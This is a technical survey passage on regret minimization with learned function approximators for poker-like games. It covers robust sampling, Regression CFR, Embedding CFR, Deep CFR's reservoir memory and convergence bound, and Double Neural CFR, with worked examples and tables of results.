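Li and colleagues tested the schemes with tables before using neural networks. They used a no-limit version of Leduc poker in which each player starts with five chips. The game has about 10,000 infosets and 600,000 histories. They first varied the batch size. Larger batches generally gave better strategies after the same number of iterations, but 5,000 blocks did as well as 10,000, so they settled on 5,000.

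They then compared sampling schemes over 1,000 iterations. Outcome sampling never got exploitability below 0.1 chips per game. Robust sampling with $k = 1$, which also plays single episodes, reached a better strategy in the same number of iterations. Larger values of $k$ did better still, and the curves for $k = 3$ and $k = 5$ were close to that of external sampling. A pass with smaller $k$ visits fewer infosets and stores fewer values before the update, which matters when each visit becomes a training example for a network. They used $k = 3$ for their later Leduc experiments.

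Comparing results by iteration favours large $k$, because each iteration does more work. When results were compared by the number of nodes visited, robust sampling with small $k$ did just as well as external sampling. So on Leduc, small $k$ saved memory per iteration but needed about the same total work to reach a given exploitability. In one-card poker with five cards, every decision has two actions, so $k = 2$ is the same as external sampling. There, $k = 1$ followed a similar curve, and robust sampling clearly beat outcome sampling for the same number of nodes.

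*Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions* (Burch, Lanctot and colleagues, 2012) proposed average-strategy sampling, an earlier scheme that also follows only some of the traverser's actions. It chooses them according to the player's average strategy so far, which concentrates the work on actions the player tends to use, whereas robust sampling spreads the work evenly.

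Li and colleagues compared robust sampling with average-strategy sampling on the same Leduc game in 2020, using 100 blocks per iteration. After 1,000 iterations, robust sampling had an exploitability of 0.50 with $k = 1$ and 0.28 with $k = 2$, against 0.58 and 0.32 for average-strategy sampling. But they set to zero the parameter that ties an action's sampling probability to the average strategy, while the original work had examined values of 1 and above. At zero, average-strategy sampling includes each action independently with probability $k/|A|$, and sometimes includes none. The result supports sampling exactly $k$ actions over sampling $k$ on average, but it does not show whether sampling uniformly is better than sampling guided by the average strategy. That question matters more in no-limit hold'em, where a player may have thousands of legal bets, most of them seldom worth making.

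## Regression CFR: the first learned regret function

CFR uses its regret table only to compute the next strategy. A function that returns a number for each infoset and action can therefore replace the table if regret matching turns its outputs into the same strategy. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill et al., 2014) introduced the first such replacement, Regression CFR (RCFR), which fits the function to the regrets while CFR runs.

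### What the function has to get right

In regret matching, a positive factor $c$ common to all the actions at an infoset cancels:

$$\frac{\max(c\,R(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(c\,R(I,a'),0)} = \frac{\max(R(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R(I,a'),0)}.$$

Multiplying every regret at an infoset by the same positive factor leaves the strategy unchanged. Regrets of 6, 2 and −4 give probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and so do regrets of 0.06, 0.02 and −0.04. The factor can differ between infosets and between iterations. Adding the same number to every regret does change the strategy. For example, adding 1 to 6, 2 and −4 gives 7, 3 and −3, which changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The size of a negative regret makes no difference as long as some other action has a positive one.

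The function can return average regrets instead of cumulative ones, because dividing by the number of iterations scales every regret equally. Brown and colleagues likewise want the outputs of Deep CFR's network to be approximately proportional to the regrets that tabular CFR would compute.

Scale still matters when fitting the function, because most fitting methods minimise squared error. An error of 0.05 hardly affects regrets of 6 and 2, but it could turn regrets of 0.06 and 0.02 into 0.01 and 0.07, which would cut the first action's probability from 0.75 to 0.125. Regrets include the external reach, so infosets that rarely come up tend to have small regrets, and even large relative errors in them add little to the squared error.

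### How Regression CFR works

Each iteration of RCFR makes a full pass through the game tree. At every infoset, the program describes each action by a list of numbers, its *features* $\varphi(I,a)$, and applies the fitted function $f^t$ to them. It multiplies the output by the number of iterations so far to estimate the cumulative regret,

$$\tilde R^t(I,a) = t\, f^t(\varphi(I,a)),$$

and regret matching on these estimates gives the next strategy. The pass computes exact instantaneous regrets, as in plain CFR. The program adds each one to the training data, together with its features, and refits the function.

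Multiplying by $t$ works because the best squared-error prediction for several examples with the same features is the mean of their targets. If an action's instantaneous regrets over three iterations are −1, 3 and 1, their mean is 1, and multiplying by 3 gives the cumulative regret of 3.

One function covers all infosets, so training it on one infoset also changes its predictions at similar ones. Waugh and colleagues chose eight features for their test game, Leduc poker: the chance of winning against a random hand, the public card's rank, the pot size, the bet the player faces, the bet the player is considering, the number of actions so far, the number of bets so far, and whether the action is a fold. These features distinguish every infoset and action, so a flexible enough function could reproduce the table exactly.

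Regression CFR's learned function was a *regression tree*. The fitting program splits the examples into two groups by a threshold on one feature, such as the size of the pot, choosing the split that reduces the squared error most. It keeps splitting the groups until the average error within each one falls below a set limit. For a new example, the tree predicts the average regret of the group the example falls into. A lower limit gives a larger and more accurate tree.

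Card abstraction is a special case of RCFR. CFR on an abstract game keeps one regret per bucket and action, the sum of the regrets of the infosets in the bucket. A regression function with one value per bucket and action would return their mean, which differs from the sum by the same factor for every action, so the strategy is the same. An abstraction fixes its buckets before solving starts, whereas RCFR regroups infosets after every iteration according to their regrets under the current strategies. Regrouping helps in parts of the game that good players never enter. The threat of a strong reply there can deter an opponent from deviating, and an abstraction designed around equilibrium play might merge the hands that make the threat effective.

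### Results in Leduc poker

Leduc's deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and a public card appears before the second betting round. A player whose card matches the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. The game has 672 infoset-action pairs.

Waugh and colleagues compared RCFR with four hand-made abstractions. In their notation, JQ.K groups jacks with queens and keeps kings separate. In the second round, all four abstractions record only whether the public card matches the player's own. The researchers ran every method for 100,000 iterations, then played 30 million hands between each pair of strategies.

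| RCFR tree, as a share of the full strategy's size | Abstraction of similar size | RCFR's winnings, thousandths of a chip per hand | Abstraction's exploitability relative to RCFR's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | JQK | 319.5 | over 3.5 times |
| 47% | J.QK | 140.3 | over 3.5 times |
| 47% | JQ.K | 14.2 | 3.5 times |
| 66% | J.Q.K | 33.7 | 16 times |

Each RCFR run improved as fast as plain CFR until it reached a plateau, and runs with larger trees reached lower plateaus. With the error limit set to zero, the tree grew to 96% of the full size and RCFR performed as well as plain CFR.

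These sizes are for the tree alone. The program also stored training data for every infoset and action, and a table for the average strategy, so RCFR saved no memory in these tests. The tests show that a small function can represent good strategies, but not that such strategies can be computed in little memory.

### How prediction errors affect total regret

Waugh and colleagues also proved a bound on RCFR's regret, but their proof contained a mistake, which Morrill corrected in *Using Regret Estimation to Solve Games Compactly* (2016). Regret matching depends only on the relative sizes of the regrets, so the proof has to rescale the predicted regrets to the same total as the true ones before comparing them. The original proof assumed that rescaling never moves the predictions further from the true regrets. In Morrill's counterexample, the true regrets are 1 and 0 and the predictions are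 0 and 0.5. The distance between them is 1.12 before rescaling and 1.41 afterwards.

If the error is the sum of the absolute differences, though, rescaling can at most double it. This leads to the corrected bound:

$$R_p^T \le |\mathcal{I}_p| \sqrt{\Delta^2 |A|\, T + 4\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\, \sum_{t=1}^T \epsilon_t}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{I}_p|$ is the number of player $p$'s infosets, $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any infoset. The error $\epsilon_t$ is the gap between the predicted and true cumulative regrets on iteration $t$, summed over the actions at the infoset where this sum is largest. Morrill's version uses the largest absolute payoff instead of $\Delta$, but one step of the proof needs the range when payoffs can be negative.

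The first term under the root is the regret of plain CFR, and the second comes from prediction errors. If every prediction is exact, the formula reduces to the plain CFR bound. Average regret still goes to zero if the sum of the errors grows more slowly than $T^2$, so errors in the cumulative regrets may grow, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of iterations.

If the tree is too small, its estimate of the *average* regret may always be off by some amount $\delta$, so that $\epsilon_t = t\delta$. The bound on average total regret then levels off at

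$$|\mathcal{I}_p| \sqrt{2\Delta\sqrt{|A|}\,\delta}.$$

This matches the plateaus in the experiments, but the bound is far too loose to predict their height. In Leduc, each player has 144 infosets and payoffs range over 26 chips, so an error of a ten-thousandth of a chip gives a limit of 13.7 chips per hand, although a player can lose at most 13. Deep CFR's convergence theorem has a similar error term.

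### Bootstrapping and negative regrets

Morrill also tested a version that keeps no training data from earlier iterations. It trains each new function on the old function's estimate combined with the new regret, so the target is

$$\frac{(t-1)\, f^{t-1}(\varphi(I,a)) + r^t(I,a)}{t}.$$

This is *bootstrapping*, which Double Neural CFR later used with neural networks. Errors in the old function carry over into the new targets and could compound. In Morrill's tests on Leduc and on a no-limit one-card game with 3,200 infoset-action pairs, bootstrapping usually made the strategies worse, but not dramatically.

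A second change, resetting negative targets to zero as CFR+ does, helped much more. Regret matching treats all negative regrets as zero, but a squared-error fit still penalises errors in predicting them. Predicting 0 for a regret of −100, for example, adds a large squared error without changing the strategy. With the reset, the tree can use its splits on the regrets that affect the strategy. This version, RCFR+, beat plain RCFR at every tree size in both games, and in Leduc it reproduced the targets perfectly with a tree less than 80% of the full size.

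In the one-card game, Morrill compared RCFR with abstractions that limit the bet sizes. Both RCFR+ versions beat every abstraction of similar size except the smallest, which allows only folding, checking or calling, and betting everything. A tree 2% more complex beat that one too.

### Other ways to turn regrets into strategies

Regret matching is one of several rules that weight each action by a function of its regret, called the *link function*, and then divide by the total weight. D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, extended RCFR to other link functions and called the result $f$-RCFR. They studied polynomial links, with weight $\max(R,0)^{p-1}$, which give regret matching when $p = 2$. They also studied the exponential link, with weight $e^{R/\tau}$, which gives the softmax function that most reinforcement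 learning programs use to choose actions.

| Link function | Strategy for regrets 6, 2, −4 | Strategy for regrets 12, 4, −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, $p = 1.5$ | 0.634, 0.366, 0 | the same |
| Polynomial, $p = 2$ | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | the same |
| Polynomial, $p = 3$ | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | the same |
| Exponential, $\tau = 2$ | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000 |

Multiplying every regret by the same positive number doesn't change the strategy that a polynomial link produces. It can change the strategy from an exponential link, which stays the same when a constant is added to every regret. A function that estimates regrets for an exponential link therefore has to reproduce the differences between them at their true size.

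D'Orazio and colleagues tightened the bound for $p = 2$ by removing the factor $\sqrt{|A|}$ in front of the prediction errors. For the exponential link, they proved that

$$\frac{R_p^T}{T} \le |\mathcal{I}_p| \left( \frac{\tau \ln |A| + 2UE}{T} + \frac{2U^2}{\tau} \right),$$

where $U$ is the largest absolute payoff and $E$ is the error in the action probabilities, summed over all iterations at the worst infoset. The number of actions enters only through its logarithm. However, the last term does not shrink with more iterations, so $\tau$ has to increase with the length of the run for the bound to approach zero. The bounds do not settle which link is better with an inaccurate function, because one measures errors in regrets and the other in probabilities.

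They tested this on Leduc and two small versions of Goofspiel, with 936 to 3,608 infosets. To control the accuracy, they used linear functions with random features. They split the infosets at random into ten groups, repeated this many times, and used group membership as the features, so more repetitions gave more accurate predictions. After 100,000 iterations, the best exponential link beat every polynomial one at moderate accuracy in Leduc (30 or 40 repetitions) and in the Goofspiel version with a shuffled prize deck (60 or 90). It had no advantage in the other version of Goofspiel or when predictions were accurate. Among the polynomial links, $p = 2$ (regret matching) was the best or close to it almost everywhere, so it remains a reasonable default.

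### Why the method stayed on small games

All of these experiments used full passes, which require a program that can visit every history in the game. A pass produces 672 regrets in Leduc but would produce over a billion in flop hold'em, and the program would have to refit its function to all of them before the next iteration.

Waugh and colleagues saw no theoretical obstacle to sampling but did not try it. Morrill was concerned about how sampling noise would combine with fitting errors, and expected low-variance methods such as probing to work best. The concern was greatest for RCFR+ because CFR+ performs poorly when regrets are noisy.

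The other obstacle was the features. RCFR used hand strength, as many poker abstractions do, so it still required someone to know what matters in the game. D'Orazio and colleagues used random features, which need no such knowledge but carry no information about which infosets are alike. Morrill suggested deep neural networks that learn their own features, if they could be made fast enough to retrain on every iteration. Brown and colleagues, who used deep networks, describe RCFR as a proof of concept.

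### Pre-trained embeddings

*No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative called Embedding CFR. It trains a neural network once, before solving starts, and keeps the regrets in a small table. The network converts each poker hand into a list of weights that add up to 1, called the hand's *embedding*. Each weight belongs to an *advisor*, which has its own regrets and strategy. The player's strategy with a given hand is the weighted average of the advisors' strategies, and the method divides the hand's regrets among the advisors using the same weights.

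For example, suppose a hand has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two advisors, where the first always calls and the second calls half the time. The player then calls with probability 0.85. If calling has a regret of 2, the first advisor's regret for calling rises by 1.4 and the second's by 0.6. Ordinary abstraction is the case where every hand has all its weight on one advisor. With intermediate weights, two similar hands can share most of their regret updates and still have different strategies.

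Fu and colleagues trained the network to predict how often each hand wins, draws and loses. They tested the method on Numeral211 hold'em, a limit game with 40 cards and three betting rounds. The second and third rounds have 2,250 and 3,957 distinct classes of hands, but each method could use only 225 advisors or buckets in the second round and 396 in the third. Over 1,024 iterations, each covering about a million sampled deals, Embedding CFR reached clearly lower exploitability than three clustering methods, including the one Libratus used. The clustering methods performed about equally well. Each run took about 34 days on 32 processor threads.

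The comparison did not include Deep CFR or any other method that fits a regret function, so it shows an advantage only over the same number of buckets. Fu and colleagues proved that an advisor's regret falls when it acts alone, but not that the full method converges to an equilibrium. The embedding compresses only the hands. The method keeps a separate set of advisors for every betting sequence and tries every action at each one. This is manageable with fixed bet sizes but not in full no-limit hold'em.

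## Deep CFR: learning advantages from stored samples

Deep CFR samples the game with external sampling, stores the advantages it observes in a large memory, and trains a neural network on that memory. It doesn't need the full passes over the game or the hand-chosen features that limited Regression CFR to small games. Brown and colleagues ran it on flop hold'em, which has over a billion infosets, using a network with 98,948 parameters. The network's only inputs are the cards the player can see and the bets so far.

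### One iteration

Deep CFR keeps one advantage network per player. The network takes an infoset $I$ and returns a number $V(I,a)$ for each action $a$, and regret matching on these numbers gives the player's current strategy. Both networks initially return 0 for every input.

In each iteration, the program first makes $K$ external-sampling passes through the game with player 1 as the traverser ($K$ is 10,000 in the main flop hold'em runs) and stores the advantages it computes in player 1's memory. It then trains a new network for player 1 on everything in that memory. Player 2's $K$ passes come next and use player 1's new network, so the updates alternate, as in most CFR programs.

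A pass is a recursive function. It takes a history and returns an estimate of the traverser's payoff from there on. What it does depends on whose turn it is:

- At a terminal history, it returns the traverser's payoff.
- At a chance event, it samples one outcome and returns the value of what follows.
- At an opponent's infoset, it gets the opponent's strategy from the opponent's network, samples one action and returns the value of what follows. It also stores the opponent's action probabilities in a separate memory, which Deep CFR later uses to train a network for the average strategy.
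- At the traverser's infoset, it gets the strategy $\sigma^t$ from the traverser's network and calls itself on every action, which gives a value $v(a)$ for each. It stores the advantages $\tilde r(I,a) = v(a) - \sum_{a'} \sigma^t(I,a')\,v(a')$ and returns the weighted average $\sum_{a'} \sigma^t(I,a')\,v(a')$.

Suppose a pass through Kuhn poker deals the queen to player 1, the traverser, and the jack to player 2. Player 1's strategy checks the queen with probability 0.8 and calls a bet half the time. The program tries checking first and samples a bet for player 2. It then tries both of player 1's replies. Folding loses one chip and calling wins two, so the strategy is worth 0.5 here. The program stores advantages of −1.5 for folding and +1.5 for calling, and returns 0.5. Back at the opening decision, it tries betting and samples a fold for player 2, which wins player 1 one chip. The opening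 decision is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the program stores −0.1 for checking and +0.4 for betting.

This pass adds two records to player 1's memory. Each is a tuple $(I, t, \tilde r^t(I))$ of the infoset, the iteration number and one advantage per action. The record leaves out player 2's card and the external reach, although CFR's regrets depend on the reach.

### Why the average record gives the right strategy

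The external reach can be left out because it already determines how often a record appears. Brown and colleagues state this as Lemma 1. For external sampling, the average of the sampled regrets over the passes that visit an infoset is the true regret divided by the external reach:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r^t(I,a) \mid \text{the pass visits } I\right] = \frac{r^t(I,a)}{\pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

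The right-hand side is the advantage, so each record is an unbiased estimate of it.

The proof is short. An external-sampling pass tries all of the traverser's actions, so it visits $I$ exactly when the sampled cards and opponent's actions lead there. Under perfect recall, every history in $I$ contains the same actions by the traverser, so one set of sampled choices can lead to at most one history in $I$. The probability of a visit is therefore the sum of the external reaches of those histories, which is $\pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)$. Sampled regrets are also right on average over all passes if a pass that misses $I$ counts as zero. Hence

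$$r^t(I,a) = \pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\tilde r^t(I,a) \mid \text{visit}\right] + \left(1 - \pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)\right) \cdot 0,$$

and dividing by the external reach gives the lemma.

Now put the records from all $T$ iterations together. Iteration $t$ adds about $K\pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)$ records for $I$, and their average is $r^t(I,a)/\pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)$. Their sum is about $K r^t(I,a)$, because the reach cancels. The average of all the records for $I$ is then approximately

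$$\frac{\sum_t K\, r^t(I,a)}{\sum_t K\, \pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)} = \frac{R^T(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every action at the infoset, so regret matching gives the same strategy from these averages as from the cumulative regrets. A network trained on squared error approximates the average of its examples, so it needs no correction for reach.

For example, suppose the program makes 10,000 passes on each of two iterations, and each pass visits a given infoset with probability 0.5 on one iteration and 0.1 on the other.

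| | One iteration | Another iteration | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records stored | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Advantage of raising | 2 | −3 | 1.17 (average record) |
| Regret of raising | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 (sum) |
| Advantage of calling | 0 | 3.5 | 0.58 (average record) |
| Regret of calling | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 (sum) |

The average record is 0.7/0.6 for raising and 0.35/0.6 for calling. Both methods give raising twice the weight of calling, so both raise with probability 2/3. Giving the two iterations equal weight would be wrong, because raising would then have an average advantage of −0.5 and the strategy would never raise.

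Deep CFR imitates Linear CFR, which weights iteration $t$ by $t$. Weighting each record by its iteration number gives an average of $\sum_t t\,r^t(I,a)$ divided by $\sum_t t\,\pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)$. The denominator is again the same for every action, so the averages are proportional to Linear CFR's regrets. If the two iterations in the table are numbers 1 and 2, the weighted averages are 0.4/0.7 for raising and 0.7/0.7 for calling, and Linear CFR's regrets are 0.4 and 0.7.

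Other sampling schemes would work if the program weighted the records properly. Brown and colleagues chose external sampling partly because it gives all the records from one iteration the same weight.

Leaving out the reach also makes the targets easier for the network to learn. The external reach shrinks quickly as a game goes on, so regrets weighted by it can differ by many orders of magnitude between infosets, and Xu and colleagues point out that networks have trouble with such targets. Deep CFR's targets are about the size of the payoffs at every infoset. Rare infosets still count for less in training, but only because they produce fewer records.

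### The reservoir memory

The averages above use every record since the first iteration, but a large game produces too many to store. Brown and colleagues limited each player's advantage memory to 40 million records. Once the memory is full, Deep CFR uses *reservoir sampling* to decide which records to keep.

Once the memory is full with $M$ records, the program keeps the $n$-th record with probability $M/n$, overwriting a stored record chosen at random. An older record was in the memory with probability $M/(n-1)$ and is not overwritten with probability $1 - 1/n$, so it remains with probability $M/n$ too. Every record produced so far therefore has the same chance of being in the memory. After 400 million records, a memory for 40 million contains a random tenth of them, with old and new iterations in roughly their original proportions. The average record for an infoset has the same expected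 value as if every record were kept, but it is noisier.

A sliding window, the obvious alternative to a reservoir, replaces the oldest record with each new one once it is full. In flop hold'em, exploitability started to rise as soon as the window filled, even when it held records from many iterations. With a reservoir, exploitability kept falling after the memory filled. CFR's guarantee depends on regret summed over the whole run, but a network trained on a window learns from only the recent part of that sum. A player could then repeat an old mistake once the records of how the opponent punished it were gone.

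The reservoir limits which versions of CFR a program can imitate. An average of stored records can reproduce any sum in which each iteration has a fixed weight, which covers plain CFR and Linear CFR. But CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, so the order of the regrets matters. If an action's regrets are −4 and then 3, CFR+ ends with a total of 3. If they are 3 and then −4, it ends with 0. The reservoir contains the same advantages in both cases, and no fixed weights turn them into CFR+'s totals. Xu and colleagues say this is why newer and faster variants, which also build on the previous iteration's total, do not fit into Deep CFR. Most of the faster variants also tolerate approximation error poorly, which gave Brown and colleagues another reason to avoid them.

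### Training a new network every time

After a player's $K$ passes, Deep CFR discards that player's network and trains a new one from random weights. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(I,t',\tilde r)\sim \mathcal{M}}\left[\, t' \sum_a \left(\tilde r(a) - V(I,a \mid \theta)\right)^2 \right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{M}$ is the player's memory and $t'$ is the iteration on which the program stored the record. On iteration $T$, the program also multiplies all the weights by $2/T$, which keeps their average near 1 as the iteration numbers grow.

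In flop hold'em, each training run took 4,000 steps with batches of 10,000 records, or 40 million examples, enough to go through a full memory once. Over 450 iterations with two players, the program would train on 36 billion examples, and training takes up most of Deep CFR's running time. For limit Texas hold'em, Brown and colleagues used 32,000 steps with batches of 20,000.

The network has seven layers. It represents each card as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the rank, one for the suit and one for the exact card. It then adds the vectors of cards dealt together, so their order makes no difference. For each position in the betting, the input contains a flag for whether a bet occurred and the size of the bet. Separate layers handle the cards and the betting before three shared layers combine them. The input includes no measure of hand strength. *D2CFR* (Li, Wang and colleagues,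 2021) changed the design so that one branch of the network estimates the value of the infoset and another estimates the values of the actions. This version beat Deep CFR by 276 mbb/g in Leduc poker and 76 mbb/g in no-limit Texas hold'em.

Deep CFR trains a new network from random weights on each iteration, even though the old network already predicts most of what the new one has to learn. Brown and colleagues also tried training a single network further on each iteration in flop hold'em, which takes less computation, but the final exploitability was about 50% higher. They suspect that a single network gets stuck in poor solutions as its target changes from one iteration to the next.

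Since nothing carries over from the old network, the learner does not have to be a neural network. In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues (2026) replaced the network with gradient-boosted trees, a method that fits many small regression trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The trees have to be fitted to a fixed dataset, which makes them awkward for most self-play methods, but Deep CFR supplies one on every iteration. With the same amount of training data per iteration, the trees reached lower exploitability than the neural networks in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a four-card version of Goofspiel. In Leduc, fitting a separate small model to each betting sequence did better still.

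The largest of these games has 512 infosets per player, so the neural networks had more parameters than a regret table would have entries. The comparison therefore shows that trees fit the data more accurately in small games, but not which learner compresses a large game better.

Milec and colleagues also tested how well the learners handle unseen situations. They removed all records with a certain card combination, such as a jack with a king, from the Leduc training data and measured the exploitability of the resulting strategies. Deep CFR and the separate small models both did worse than with full data, and Deep CFR did much worse than the small models. When the missing combination was two queens, Deep CFR failed to learn a coherent strategy and the small models' results varied widely between runs. Leduc is a hard test because it has only three ranks, so a learner has few similar hands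 to generalise from. Flop hold'em has far more similar hands, and Deep CFR depends on generalising between them. The memory has room for 40 million records and the game has over a billion infosets, so at any time most infosets have no record.

### When no action has a positive value

If the network predicts no positive advantage at an infoset, Deep CFR always plays the action with the highest prediction, whereas the original CFR plays all actions with equal probability. In flop hold'em, using equal probabilities instead raised the final exploitability by about 50%, as much as reusing the old network did.

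The size of this effect is surprising at first, because the rule almost never matters in a table. In every record, the advantages weighted by the current strategy add up to zero. Regret matching makes the strategy proportional to the positive regrets, so $\sum_a \max(R(a),0)\,\tilde r(a) = 0$. Adding the new record to the old totals therefore gives

$$\sum_a \max(R(a),0)\,\left(R(a) + \tilde r(a)\right) = \sum_a \max(R(a),0)^2.$$

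If any old total was positive, the right-hand side is positive, so at least one new total must be positive. So when regrets are stored in a table, an infoset that has had a positive regret always has at least one from then on.

A network's prediction errors break this rule, most easily where the right move is obvious. Once the strategy always plays one action, that action's advantage is exactly 0 in every new record, so its average shrinks towards zero while the other actions' averages stay clearly negative. Suppose the averages are 0.02, −3 and −4. A prediction error of 0.05 can turn the first one into −0.03. Choosing each action with equal probability would then mean playing the two bad ones two thirds of the time and losing about 2.3 chips per visit, whereas Deep CFR's rule still picks the right action.

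The rule does not weaken CFR's convergence proof. When no action has positive regret, the term in the proof that depends on the strategy is zero, so any strategy is allowed.

### Which choices mattered

Brown and colleagues tested these choices one at a time in flop hold'em.

| Change to Deep CFR | Effect on exploitability |
|---|---|
| Keep training one network instead of starting again | Ends about 50% higher |
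| Equal probabilities when no prediction is positive | Ends about 50% higher |
| Sliding window instead of a reservoir | Stops falling once the memory is full, then rises |
| No weighting by iteration number | Ends about the same, but falls more slowly |

Five repeats of the standard version had a standard deviation of 2.25 mbb/g at iteration 450. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of about 37 mbb/g in flop hold'em, so a 50% increase is around eight times that standard deviation. All the tests used a single game, and the effects could differ in games with other structures.

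Walton and Lisy (2021) independently reproduced the algorithm in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*. They also trained a new advantage network on each iteration, with 750 steps and batches of 2,048. After a search over network sizes and between 15,000 and 100,000 passes per iteration, their runs did slightly better than the published results.

### The convergence theorem

Brown and colleagues also proved a bound on Deep CFR's regret, which they call Theorem 1. It depends on the network's *excess loss*, which is its average squared error on the memory minus the lowest error that any function could achieve there. The lowest error is above zero when the memory contains several different records for one infoset, because no function can match them all. In the form given in the paper's appendix, if the excess loss is at most $\epsilon$ on every iteration, then with probability at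 least $1-\rho$,

$$\frac{R_p^T}{T} \le \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt 2}{\sqrt{\rho K}}\right) \frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal{I}_p| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T} + 4\, |\mathcal{I}_p| \sqrt{|A|\, \Delta\, \epsilon}.$$

The first term is the bound for external sampling, with $K$ passes per iteration instead of one. At 95% confidence, 10,000 passes cut the bracket from 7.3 to 1.06, so sampling adds almost nothing to the number of iterations the bound requires. This term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, leaving only the second. By Corollary 1, with high probability the average regret approaches a limit of at most $4|\mathcal{I}_p|\sqrt{|A|\Delta\epsilon}$.

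The proof builds on Morrill's bound for Regression CFR. Multiplying all the regrets at an infoset by the same positive number doesn't change the regret-matching strategy, so the proof can multiply the network's output by the number of records at the infoset before comparing it with the cumulative regret. The error in the cumulative regret is then the number of records times the error in the average. The proof sums these errors over all infosets and bounds the total by the excess loss.

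The last step contains a slip. The excess loss is an average of *squared* errors, but the proof uses it as if it were an average of the errors themselves. Putting the square back replaces $\epsilon$ with its square root, so the limit becomes

$$4\, |\mathcal{I}_p| \sqrt{|A|\, \Delta\, \sqrt{\epsilon}}.$$

A check of the units confirms this. Regret and $\Delta$ are in chips and $\epsilon$ is in squared chips, so the corrected limit comes out in chips and the published one does not. Both limits fall as the fit improves and reach zero when it is perfect, but the corrected limit falls more slowly. To halve it, the excess loss has to fall by a factor of 16, compared with 4 for the published limit.

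### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the memory never fills up. A pass stores at most one record per infoset, so room for $K \cdot |\mathcal{I}_p| \cdot T$ records is enough. For flop hold'em, with 10,000 passes per iteration and 450 iterations, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ records. The actual memory held 4 × 10⁷ and filled up during the runs. Brown and colleagues expected reservoir sampling to work well because it keeps an unbiased sample. Their experiments support this, but they did not prove it.

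They also proved the theorem only for equal weights. The experiments weighted each record by its iteration number, as Linear CFR does, and nobody had yet established a convergence rate for Linear CFR with sampling.

The assumption of a small excess loss is hard to satisfy in a very large game, because many infosets appear in the memory only once. For these infosets, the best possible function on the memory returns the single record exactly, including its noise. Suppose the only record for the queen in Kuhn poker gives calling an advantage of +1.5, because player 2 happened to hold the jack. The true advantage is 1/6. A network that correctly predicts 1/6 has an error of 1.33 on this record, and all of it counts as excess loss. The network would have to memorise such noise to make $\epsilon$ small, but Deep CFR works in large games because the network generalises.

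### Why the bound cannot predict results

Even when all its assumptions hold, the bound is as loose as the one for Regression CFR. In Leduc poker, the square root of the excess loss has to be below 0.0000065 chips before the corrected bound drops below the 13 chips a player can lose in a hand. In flop hold'em, with around 500 million infosets per player and payoffs that range over more than ten big blinds, it would have to be below 10⁻²⁰ big blinds to guarantee an average regret of less than one big blind per game. In practice, the strategy was exploitable by less than a twentieth of a big blind.

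Most of the looseness comes from the factor $|\mathcal{I}_p|$. The bound adds up the regret at all infosets as if a player could reach every one with certainty in the same game, and as if every prediction error did as much harm as possible. Deep CFR's proof also counts errors in predicting negative regrets, which don't affect the strategy as long as another action has a positive one. D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright (2019), in *Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms*, count only errors in the positive parts of regrets and expect their tighter analysis to improve Deep CFR's bound as well. With three actions, though, the limit would fall by a factor of only about 1.3.

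The form of the bound does match the experiments. One term shrinks with more iterations and more passes, and the other depends only on how well the network fits. In flop hold'em, Deep CFR improved more slowly with fewer passes per iteration but reached the same final exploitability. With fewer training steps per iteration, it improved just as fast at first but ended with higher exploitability. Larger networks lowered the final exploitability, up to a certain size.

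## Double Neural CFR: adding new regrets to a network's own output

Deep CFR keeps up to 40 million records per player and trains a new network on them in every iteration, whereas Double Neural CFR keeps no regret records from earlier iterations. Its regret network already estimates the cumulative regrets, so Li and colleagues add each iteration's sampled regrets to the network's output and train the network to return the sum. Morrill had tried the same kind of bootstrapping with regression trees. Double Neural CFR's second network learns the average strategy in a similar way.

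Bootstrapping saves memory and keeps the previous total available, so a program can reset negative totals to zero as CFR+ does. A reservoir of records does not allow this. In their experiments, Li and colleagues label Double Neural CFR as the network version of sampled CFR+, although the loss they write down has no reset.

### One update

In each iteration, the program draws $b$ blocks for each player by robust sampling, which can follow only some of the traverser's actions. Wherever a player has to act, regret matching on the network's outputs gives the strategy. The program stores the sampled regrets at the traverser's infosets, adds up the records that belong to the same infoset, and trains the network on the targets

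$$y^t(I,a) = R(I,a \mid \theta^{t-1}) + \tilde r^t(I,a).$$

Here $R(I,a \mid \theta^{t-1})$ is the output of the network with its old weights, and $\tilde r^t(I,a)$ is the regret averaged over the $b$ blocks. Training fits new weights $\theta^t$ by minimising the squared distance to these targets.

One network covers both players. The program samples blocks for both players before training, so it updates them at the same time, whereas Deep CFR alternates between them. When no output at an infoset is positive, the program plays all actions with equal probability, the rule that did worse in Deep CFR's tests.

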